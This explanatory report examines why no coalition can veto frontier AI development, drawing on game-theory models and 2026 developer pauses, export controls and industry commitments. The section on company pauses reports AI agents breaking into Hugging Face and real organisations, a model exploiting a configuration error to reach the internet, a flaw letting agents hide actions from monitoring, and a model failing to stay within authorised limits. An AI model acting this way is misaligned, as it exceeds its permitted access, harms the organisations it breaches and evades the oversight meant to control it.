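# Why no coalition holds a veto over frontier AI development, and what could create one

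## What would a veto over frontier AI be?

A veto over frontier AI development would let its holder, by refusing consent, stop anyone, anywhere, from training or releasing one of the most capable AI models. As of 4 December 2026, no state, company or international body holds this power, nor does any group of them. Some actors hold partial vetoes, which let them stop one developer, keep a model out of one market, or hold back a release while training continues.

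Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, had planned to begin training its next model in November 2026. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that training would start in January instead, or later if the company was still not satisfied with its safety progress. No particular incident prompted the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

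Suppose that in January Anthropic is satisfied and its engineers are ready to begin the training run. The company's own management could forbid it. The US government has jurisdiction over the company and might be able to stop the run, if officials had the legal authority and used it in time. A firm that supplies the chips or the data centre might cut the project off. The governments of China and France could object, but the run would start anyway unless they used sabotage or force. None of the parties with some power over Anthropic could be confident of stopping a similar run at Alibaba, in China, in the same week.

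### What there is to stop

An AI model of this type is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. To train it, a developer runs huge quantities of data through specialised chips and adjusts the weights until the model performs well. The first and largest stage of training is pretraining, which is what Anthropic postponed. The developer releases the model when it lets outsiders use it. It can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access (a closed model), which it can later withdraw, or it can publish the weights for anyone to download (an open-weight model), after which nobody can recall the copies. Before release, the company can use the model itself, so blocking only release leaves a capable system in use inside the company.

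*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), a study of possible institutions for governing AI, defines frontier AI as the general-purpose models that use the most training compute yet and may pose significant risks to national security. Compute is the computing power needed to train or run a model. Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Belfield reports that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, some 10,000 times as many as GPT-2.

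Defining frontier AI by the size of its training run is convenient for a regulator, because a company knows before a run how much compute it will use but often learns what a model can do only after training it. By 2024 several governments had therefore chosen compute thresholds, such as 10²⁶ FLOP, that trigger extra scrutiny. Compute has since become a poorer guide to capability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 6% of that threshold. Yet on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, Kimi K2.5 scores 148 and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150, with overlapping margins of error. Epoch's compute estimate for GPT-5 is also below 10²⁶ FLOP, though Epoch labels it speculative. If the estimates are roughly right,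 a coalition that acted only at 10²⁶ FLOP would have missed both models. Belfield warned that the case for governing AI through compute would weaken if better algorithms reduced the need for it.

In a post of 30 November 2026, which NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) summarises, OpenAI proposed a different trigger, with thresholds based mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is a closer measure of capability than compute is. But a developer can measure it only once a model is at least partly trained, so it is more useful for halting a training run than for refusing permission to start one.

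From here on, "frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the projects that train them, regardless of how much compute they use.

### Blocking development and blocking rules

Much of the theory of vetoes comes from the study of legislatures. In a 2002 book, the political scientist George Tsebelis used the term "veto player" for an actor whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. When there are more veto players, or their preferences are further apart, fewer changes are acceptable to all of them, so existing policy is more likely to survive.

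The status quo in frontier AI is continued development, since companies train models unless somebody stops them. A government that can block a treaty or a bill is a veto player in Tsebelis's sense, but its veto is over rules, so using it lets the training runs continue. A permanent member's veto in the UN Security Council has the same effect because it prevents the Council from restricting developers.

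A toy example with invented numbers illustrates the reversal. The strictness of AI rules runs from 0 (no limits) to 10 (no frontier training at all), and three governments must all agree to any change. They prefer levels of 8, 6 and 1, and each rejects any proposal that is farther from its preferred level than the current rules are. If the current level is 0, the government that prefers 1 will refuse anything stricter than 2, so the three can agree on 2 at most, however worried the other two are.

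Suppose the same governments, with the same preferences, start at 10 instead, so that nobody may train a frontier model until all three consent. The government at 8 will refuse anything looser than 6, and the others must accept that limit. The only change is that training now remains prohibited when the governments disagree.

So a veto over development needs a default of no training without consent. But the existing veto players have a say in establishing that default. The government at 1 would reject it if asked to approve it, because it would rather have no rule than a rule of at least 6.

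### Law, supply and the number of projects

A veto can rest on law or on control of something that a project needs. In the legal form Belfield describes, companies would notify the government of a planned training run, then submit a risk assessment. In time, they might need approval before starting the run, as is already required for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. Regulators could also require independent tests before authorising a model's release. These powers would apply only within the regulator's jurisdiction.

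Control of supply can reach further. By Belfield's count, many steps in the production of advanced AI chips have only one to three companies, whereas each of the nuclear-related goods in his comparison has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. A company at one of those steps, or a government that controls its exports, could hold up a project abroad without legal authority over it. But refusing to sell affects only future deliveries, so a project that already has its chips can carry on. Belfield would combine the two forms, so that only developers who submit to oversight may accumulate enough chips for a frontier run.

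A veto over one project would also delay frontier AI much less than a veto over all of them. According to WPXI, Amodei says that US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, stopping only the leader would hold the frontier still for roughly a few months, until the next US company caught up. Stopping every US company would hold it still for roughly six to twelve months. Some caution is warranted, since Amodei is a chief executive who thinks a full stop is infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would get there first. His figures may also understate the delay, since followers who learn from the leader's models could slow down once the leader stops.

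### Five conditions for a working veto

A coalition would have to meet five conditions to hold a full veto. Every institution and proposal in the rest of this report is tested against them.

1. Coverage. The coalition's consent must be necessary for every project capable of frontier training. Without coverage, a holdout (a capable state or company that stays outside) carries on and may overtake those who stopped.
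2. Knowledge. Members must know which projects exist and what they are doing. A coalition without it cannot forbid a run that it has not heard of, and its members will suspect one another of cheating.
3. A rule for deciding. It must be clear in advance who votes and how many votes it takes to approve, halt or resume a run. Otherwise the members may agree that a project is dangerous and still be arguing about procedure when it finishes.
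4. Enforcement. The coalition needs some means of making a refusal stick, such as cutting off chips or closing a data centre. If it has none, a developer can treat the refusal as advice.
5. Durability. The arrangement has to outlast elections, commercial pressure and technical progress that makes training cheaper. A coalition that lacks durability loses members just when leaving pays best.

Not knowing what rivals are doing is already a problem for companies that say they favour caution. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI complained in its November post that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival laboratories followed comparable standards. A developer in that position cannot tell whether its restraint slows the whole field or only itself.

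### Whom a coalition would have to cover

The leading US developers in late 2026 are Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) records that all three released new flagship models within ten days of one another in November. Meta and xAI also train large models. Chinese developers include Alibaba, which launched its closed Qwen4-Max in the same fortnight, and Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek, which have published the weights of their main models. Mistral AI, in France, is the European developer that a coalition would have to bring in. This count is close to Belfield's 2024 estimate that frontier governance could concentrate on five to ten companies, but these companies answer to at least three governments.

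Open-weight models complicate coverage, because their developers could catch up if only the closed developers halted. The most recent measurement of the open-weight lag, which Epoch AI published in October 2026 and lists in *Open-weight models*, covers cyber capabilities. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on that test, matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. For general capability, Epoch AI's latest figure is an average lag of four months between January and late May 2026.

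The general figure depends on a lenient method. For each day in the period, Epoch took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. When Epoch instead required the open model to score strictly higher than the model it was catching, the lag grew to six months. Epoch also thinks its method may understate the gap, since open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and closed labs do not always release their best work.

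Government testers have found a similar gap. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) puts GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged the same model significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models. A lag of four to seven months seems fair, with the longer end more plausible for cyber work.

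A model that far behind can still do damage. In October, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had taken security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet shipped to users and turned them into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. If a coalition halted every closed laboratory but left open-weight developers alone, it could expect a model close to today's frontier to be free to download by mid-2027.

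### How fast it would have to decide

Epoch AI reports that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. A body that took six months to decide would therefore be ruling on models about seven points behind the frontier, nearly the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. New models also come out less than six months apart. According to OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence*, the company released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 in early September. It released GPT-6.2 on 17 November.

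The coalition's workload depends heavily on the stage at which it intervenes. Belfield assumed in 2024 that only a few companies could carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year each. With five to ten companies, that means between five and twenty approvals a year, each for a project that takes months to plan and months to run. Approving releases would require far more decisions. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counts 44 models released in 2026 by 18 November from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta alone, 12 of them in the last six weeks. Many were lighter versions that a sensible threshold would let through, but someone would first have to identify them.

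## Why is restraint hard to organise even among those who want it?

In September 2026 several heads of frontier AI companies said that development should slow down, and their companies kept competing. They may not have meant it, but even developers who want to slow down can fail to, because one of them misjudges a danger, fears losing a race, would rather let others make the sacrifice, or doubts that the others will slow down. Economists and philosophers have simple models of all four problems.

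### One misjudgement is enough

Suppose five developers could each carry out a project that is in fact too dangerous. All five care only about the common good, and each goes ahead only if it judges the project safe. Each has a 10% chance of judging wrongly, independently of the others. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one goes ahead.

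Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). If each of N developers independently has a probability p of wrongly deciding to proceed, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, which approaches 1 as N grows. This can happen even if no developer is greedy or biased, because the most optimistic developer decides for everyone, and a larger group is likely to contain a more extreme optimist.

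Voting changes the odds, but the effect depends heavily on the voting rule. The table adds a second case, in which the project is safe but each developer has a 10% chance of thinking it dangerous.

| Rule for five developers | Dangerous project goes ahead | Safe project is stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Any one may proceed | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three of five must approve | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Any one may block | 0.001% | 41% |

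Giving every member a veto therefore creates the unilateralist's curse in reverse, because the most pessimistic member decides. Bostrom and colleagues give the permanent members of the UN Security Council as an example. If dangerous and safe projects are equally common, individual vetoes do better than a majority vote only when a disaster is at least 47 times as bad as losing a safe project. Someone who expects a disaster to be irreversible could easily accept that ratio, but someone who expects AI to cure diseases soon might not.

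The figures also depend on developers making errors independently. That is doubtful for frontier AI, because developers hire from one another, read the same research and run similar tests. If all five always made the same mistakes, the dangerous project would go ahead 10% of the time under every rule in the table.

Developers could instead correct for the curse on their own, by demanding stronger evidence before they act. In one version of the model, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of four agents should proceed only if its estimate of the project's value is at least one standard deviation above zero. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, similarly objects that the curse mostly affects agents who ignore their own fallibility. That seems right, but each developer would need to know roughly how many others could act, and to trust that they are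 correcting in the same way.

Another objection, this one historical, comes from *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, which points out that Bostrom and colleagues themselves doubt whether conformity would have improved the past. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. They reply that the curse may have done good where society discouraged independent action too strongly. That reasoning seems unlikely to apply to frontier AI, where investors and customers reward whoever goes first.

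A vote among capable developers also leaves out anyone who thought the work too dangerous to begin, which tilts the result towards approval. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations, one of which wants a vote on a shared project but will go ahead whatever the result. They see a case for excluding that nation from the vote, though this would not stop it from going ahead. Leaving each nation to pass its own laws would not solve the problem either, because the most permissive government would then decide for the rest.

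### Fear of losing

Unlike the developers in that model, the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) may care who builds the AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity and ranges from 0 (the team does not care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

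Suppose µ is 2, enmity is 1, and no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If there are two teams, one that cuts its safety by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by half a point. But it also adds a point of risk in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss cancel, so neither team has a reason to cut safety, and the risk of disaster is zero.

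With five teams, the same cut in safety still adds half a point to a team's chance of winning. But the added risk now lowers its chance of winning without a disaster by only a fifth of a point, since it would have won only one time in five. So all the teams cut safety. As they do, winning becomes worth less, because the winner is more likely to cause a disaster. They stop at a safety level of 0.4, where the risk of disaster is 60%.

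The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give the following risks for µ = 2:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody's capability is known | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Halving the enmity between teams considerably reduces the risk of disaster. More surprisingly, the risk rises when every team knows every other team's capability. The leader then wins, but its lead limits its safety level, which equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity. A leader that is 0.2 ahead, with enmity at 1, runs an 80% risk of disaster. Frontier AI looks like this case, because test scores are public and US companies are, by Amodei's account, rarely more than a few months apart.

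This need not count against the second condition for a working veto, that members know what the others are doing, because the harmful knowledge in the model is about capability and the teams have no way to make an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that friendlier teams could agree to take more care than the race allows, and they warn that secrecy makes such agreements harder to reach. It would still be wise for inspectors to report on a developer's precautions without telling its rivals how far ahead it is.

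Having fewer teams is not always safer either. If skill matters much more than cutting corners, and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams reduce the risk because a weak team that takes big gambles is less likely to win.

The most disputed assumption is that there is a single race with a single winner. AI companies have shared a market for years, and a company that releases an unreliable model can lose customers. Enmity between rivals is easier to find. Amodei fears that authoritarian states would get there first, so he would presumably mind a victory by some rivals much more than by others.

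### A treaty that nobody has to join

Even without a race, states may prefer that others make the sacrifices for safety. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) models an agreement that no outside authority can enforce. In the simplest version, a state that restrains itself bears a cost c and gives a benefit b to every state, including itself.

Suppose there are 20 states, and each one that restrains itself loses c = 5 but gives every state, including itself, a benefit of b = 2. A state that restrains itself alone loses 5 and gains only 2, so none does. If all 20 restrain themselves, each gains 40 and loses 5, for a net gain of 35 each and 700 in total.

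Barrett lets each state choose whether to sign, and assumes that every signatory keeps its word. The signatories then act together. If there are k of them, restraint leaves each with 2k − 5, which is positive once there are three. In general, the stable size is the smallest whole number above c/b, here 2.5. (If c/b is itself a whole number, a group of that size only breaks even.)

| | Three states sign | All 20 restrain themselves |
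|---|---|---|
| Each signatory gets | 1 | 35 |
| Each outsider gets | 6 | – |
| Total for all states | 105 | 700 |

If one of the three states left, the other two would each lose 1 by continuing to hold back, so they would stop holding back, and the payoff of the state that left would fall from 1 to 0. Each of the three therefore stays. A fourth state would not join, because its payoff would fall from 6 to 3.

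A treaty among all 20 states does not last. A state that leaves raises its payoff from 35 to 38, because the other 19 keep restraining themselves, which still gives them 33 each. They could threaten to abandon restraint if a state leaves, but the threat is not credible because each of them would lose 33 by carrying it out.

Barrett concludes that the difficulty of deterring free riders is what limits cooperation, since his coalition is small even though every signatory is honest. For frontier AI, this means that perfect verification might still leave most states outside, because inspectors can only show that members are keeping a commitment that outsiders never made.

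The coalition shrinks as the gains from cooperation grow. If b were only 0.3, 17 of the 20 states would sign, but the total gain from full cooperation would be just 20. When the total gain is 700, only three sign. One remedy is to make states worse off if they stay out, which Barrett says the Montreal Protocol did for the ozone layer through trade sanctions against non-members.

The model assumes identical states. Barrett admits that real states differ, and in AI the United States and China matter far more than the other 18 would. Fewer participants would help, since with the same costs and benefits three of five developers would hold back. The assumption that each act of restraint is equally useful is weaker, because if three of five developers stop, the other two can still build the dangerous system and may also pick up the others' customers.

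### When one holdout ruins it for everyone

Suppose instead that restraint works only if every developer takes part. A developer that races then can't benefit from the others' restraint, because its own racing destroys the benefit. If racing is bad enough, each developer would prefer to hold back if the rest do too. Game theorists call this an assurance game. It has two stable outcomes, one where all hold back and one where all race, and each developer's choice depends on what it expects the others to do.

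Whether a developer will hold back when others do depends on how dangerous it thinks racing is. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 0, winning alone +100 and losing control of the AI −1,000. If p is the probability of losing control, the expected value of racing alone is 100(1 − p) − 1,000p, which is positive when p is below 1/11, or about 9.1%. A developer that puts the risk below that level would race even if it were sure that everyone else would hold back.

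To see what happens when the rival races, we need a few more invented numbers. Losing the race costs 100, two racers have equal chances of winning, and a second racer does not change the risk of losing control. The expected payoffs for a developer who believes the risk is 5%, and for one who believes it is 20%, are then:

| What happens | Believes 5% | Believes 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
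| It races alone | +45 | −120 |
| Both race | −50 | −200 |
| It holds back, rival races | −145 | −280 |

The developer who puts the risk at 5% does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If both developers put it at 5%, both race and get −50, when they could have had 0 by holding back. This is the prisoners' dilemma. Reassurance doesn't help, because racing is even more attractive to a developer who is confident that its rival will hold back. Only a penalty or new evidence of danger would change this developer's choice.

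A developer that puts the risk at 20% wants to do what its rival does. On these numbers, it should hold back if it thinks the rival is more than 40% likely to hold back. With four rivals, any of whom can ruin the outcome, it must think it more than 40% likely that all four will hold back, which means about 80% for each if their choices are independent. If even one of the four puts the risk at 5%, that confidence would be misplaced, because the most optimistic developer determines the outcome, as in the unilateralist's curse.

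The worried developer should hold back, even if no one else does, if joining the race would raise the risk from 20% to more than 28%, for example because both developers would hurry. If its presence would make the race safer, it has a stronger reason to join.

Work on climate treaties gives some reason to doubt that fear of catastrophe will be enough to organise restraint. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, finds that treaties can easily keep countries short of a catastrophic threshold if the countries know where it is and the benefit of avoiding it far exceeds the cost. If they are unsure where it lies, coordination normally collapses. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be makes no such difference. The experiments in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* found the same pattern. A known threshold produced a coordination game, but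 uncertainty about the threshold turned it back into a prisoners' dilemma. Nobody knows which AI model, if any, will be the first that its developers cannot control, so each developer can hope that its own next model will still be controllable.

Repeated dealings might help, since a developer that cheats today can suffer for it later. Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, models AI developers this way and concludes that they can keep cooperating if shared knowledge is valuable enough, verification is affordable and punishment is credible. These conditions are sensible, but the result is shaky because Young only sketches the proof and relies on a theorem for perfect monitoring, whereas the model's audits miss a fifth of the violations they look for. Later punishment also does little to deter a developer that expects to win outright.

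### What developers say they would do

A developer in an assurance game would offer to hold back if its rivals did. Anthropic has moved towards such an offer. Its Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The original version, from September 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Participants in a LessWrong discussion, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, disagree about whether the company meant to pause even if others did not.

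Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, now separates what the company plans to do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally because of a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that this situation had not yet arisen. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

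Some commitments in the same policy apply only where Anthropic can be confident that other relevant developers are also following the industry-wide recommendations. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), in force from 2 April, keeps these commitments. As written, they match how the developer who believes 20% would behave. But Anthropic judges for itself whether it is confident enough, so a company that never meant to stop could write the same clause. Anthropic's case for carrying on also assumes that its presence makes the race safer. Any developer that thinks itself more careful than its rivals can make the same claim, even though they cannot all be right.

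In "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei called for capabilities to improve more slowly so that safety work could keep up, but not for a moratorium. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* summarises his three steps: outside evaluators with the same access as employees, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and an international effort that includes authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, but Amodei wrote that going further would require coordination across the industry, according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*. He also asked for antitrust waivers, since competition law might prevent rivals from agreeing to slow down.

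Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the same day that he agreed on the need to pace frontier development and that OpenAI would accept such evaluators too. A day later, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, he wrote that companies did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation to start building confidence in their safety. Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, replied only that "Dario is right". Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed independent auditors and wanted mechanisms that would make pacing "more than just talk", but also called for the benefits of AI to spread faster.

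Such agreement is weak evidence for the assurance reading. In the table above, the developer that believes the 5% figure does best when it races and its rival holds back, so it too would gain by praising restraint. The promise to admit evaluators is more informative, because evaluators with employee-level access would make it harder to race in secret. But they do not limit how fast a company trains its models, and Outlook India observed that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

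The replies that would matter most for the third step were discouraging. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI.

Employees at frontier laboratories have also taken up the cause in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", but their signatures cannot bind their employers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, links the letter to the question of what pacing would mean. Amodei's second essay, which Mowshowitz reviews, proposes principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent AI systems from fully taking over the work of improving AI. A law could hold even the optimists to that limit, at least within one country.

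Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is less charitable. He agrees that commercial competition is making AI more dangerous, but observes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when its chief executive proposed slowing down. He questions whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all.

A slowdown that preserves everyone's position is worth more to the leader than to those behind. If mutual restraint has a payoff of +40 for the leader, the leader will prefer it to racing alone once it puts the risk above 5.5%. A follower who values being held in second place at −30 will want to race until it puts the risk above 11.8%. The leader may therefore sincerely support a slowdown at a level of risk that would not persuade its rivals, so its support is weaker evidence of danger than it seems.

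Anthropic's decision to postpone its next training run from November to January does not fit the assurance game neatly, since a developer who needs reassurance would not go first. The race model may explain it better. If Anthropic was still ahead, as Karpf thought in September, it could give up part of its lead for safety and still expect to stay ahead. A delay of several months would have been a harder test of its restraint.

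## Who can stop a frontier model today?

A developer has more power over its models than anyone else. It can cancel a training run, keep a finished model in-house or withdraw one already on sale. OpenAI and Anthropic both used this power in the months before Anthropic's November postponement, mostly after their models had broken into systems they were not supposed to access.

### What the companies stopped

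In July, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. On 18 August OpenAI announced that, for two weeks, it had paused reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a developer rewards a model for completing tasks, on models meant for release. It was also holding back its largest planned training run, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, and did not start it until 28 August. Meta, according to that headline, was speeding up at the time.

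The second pause began in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. This time OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company set teams of agents to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the previously unknown flaws the agents found, and resumed training on 1 October. OpenAI said the pause lasted 11 days, as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

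OpenAI itself decided when it was safe to resume. The safety groups METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards. The Straits Times reports that the two groups had not verified the fixes as of late October.

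OpenAI also held back a release. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Seven weeks later OpenAI released GPT-6.2.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached real organisations during misconfigured tests. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks.

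These episodes are good evidence that a developer can stop a frontier project at short notice, but much weaker evidence on whether it would stop for long. OpenAI's two training pauses add up to about 25 days. Even if the company had stood still for all of that time, it would have lost roughly one point on Epoch AI's index at the recent pace of progress.

### Who inside a company can refuse

Both companies have a body that is meant to be able to overrule management. OpenAI's is the Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the non-profit foundation that controls the company. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general stated that the committee can require safety measures, including a halt to a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee also reviews how OpenAI develops its models, but its explicit power to halt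 applies to releases. News reports attribute the 2026 pauses to the company and do not mention the committee.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can stop a training run only indirectly. Its trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, hold a special class of shares that lets them elect a majority of the directors. To stop a run, they would have to elect directors willing to forbid it, and the new board would then have to instruct or replace the chief executive. This process could change the company's course over a year or two, but it would probably be too slow to stop a run due to start next week. According to Anthropic's 2023 description of the Trust, a large enough supermajority of shareholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

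The committee is therefore the better emergency brake and the Trust has the wider reach. Neither can do anything about another company's models.

### Why companies cannot bind one another

A company that stops alone takes a commercial risk, which is why Anthropic no longer promises to pause regardless of what its rivals do. A contract under which they all stop would address that risk, but it could violate competition law. The Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, forbids agreements in restraint of trade, and courts usually treat a deal between rivals to limit output as illegal without considering their reasons. EU law has a similar ban.

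Safety is a weak defence against an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The US Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI companies that agreed to postpone training for six months would face the same reasoning. A court would also not enforce such an agreement, so a company that broke it would owe the others nothing.

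The law allows more than this might suggest. Each company may stop on its own, even after seeing a rival do so. Rivals may lobby together for a law that slows them all down. They may also write joint safety standards, which courts judge by weighing benefits against harms. The Defense Production Act allows the US government to sponsor voluntary agreements that give participants a defence against antitrust claims. Altman's view that companies need not wait for an exemption is therefore right about sharing safety information, but Amodei's request for a waiver makes sense for an agreement on the pace of development.

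A waiver would make an agreement legal, but it would not make Meta sign, and it would have no effect on Alibaba. Even the companies' existing plans for cooperation are narrow. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been meeting since July to set up a private standards body by early 2027. Its planned tasks include defining how companies should report incidents.

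### The June suspension

The US government has come closest to vetoing another party's frontier model. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from letting any foreign national use two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a licence. The order applied worldwide and covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Fable 5 was on general sale, and Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, available to selected users.

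Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everyone but kept its other models available. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the government's restriction the first known US use of export controls to regulate a particular frontier model.

Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026) reports that the government acted because Amazon had found what it said was a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes that this justified a recall. The company had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique uncovered a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and it said that rival models could find them without a bypass. It argued that applying the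 same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases, but it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a single company. The letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation would require, according to Lawfare. Commerce undersecretary Kessler, quoted by S&P Global, says it also doesn't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. One department can therefore withdraw a model in an afternoon. That speed counts in its favour under the third condition, a clear rule for deciding, but the developer learns the rule only when the letter arrives.

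The legal basis for the Commerce Department's export controls on advanced AI models is shaky. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds. One is a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia, but Commerce applied it to foreigners of every nationality.

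Both grounds assume that letting a foreigner use a model exports it. But the user receives only answers to prompts, never the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers it a considerable stretch to call this a release of technology. Commerce itself had said in three advisory opinions since 2009 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Commerce's best reply would probably be to point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. But export rules already exempt the machine-readable form of ordinary software from this kind of control, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct source code from it.

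An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, so the courts may not settle the question until it issues another.

The suspension ended in stages. On 26 June, Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and some trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June, it lifted the controls on both models after 18 days, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the company agreed in return to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for future models. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*.

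Those terms may matter more than the 18 days, because they give officials a say before the next release. In the same month, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. OpenAI complied without being ordered to, though it objected to making the practice a long-term default. A company that has seen a competitor lose its best product overnight has good reason to agree to such requests.

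Even so, Commerce restricted access to the model, and Anthropic remained free to train. The ban on foreign employees was the part of the order that came closest to restricting development, and it would have hampered research if it had lasted. If Fable 5 had been an open-weight model, the order would have come too late to restrict access.

### An accord without a stop button

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised four layers of control: monitoring of its models during training and deployment, an internal team to check the monitoring, an independent external auditor, and a committee of independent directors to receive the reports and make sure problems are fixed.

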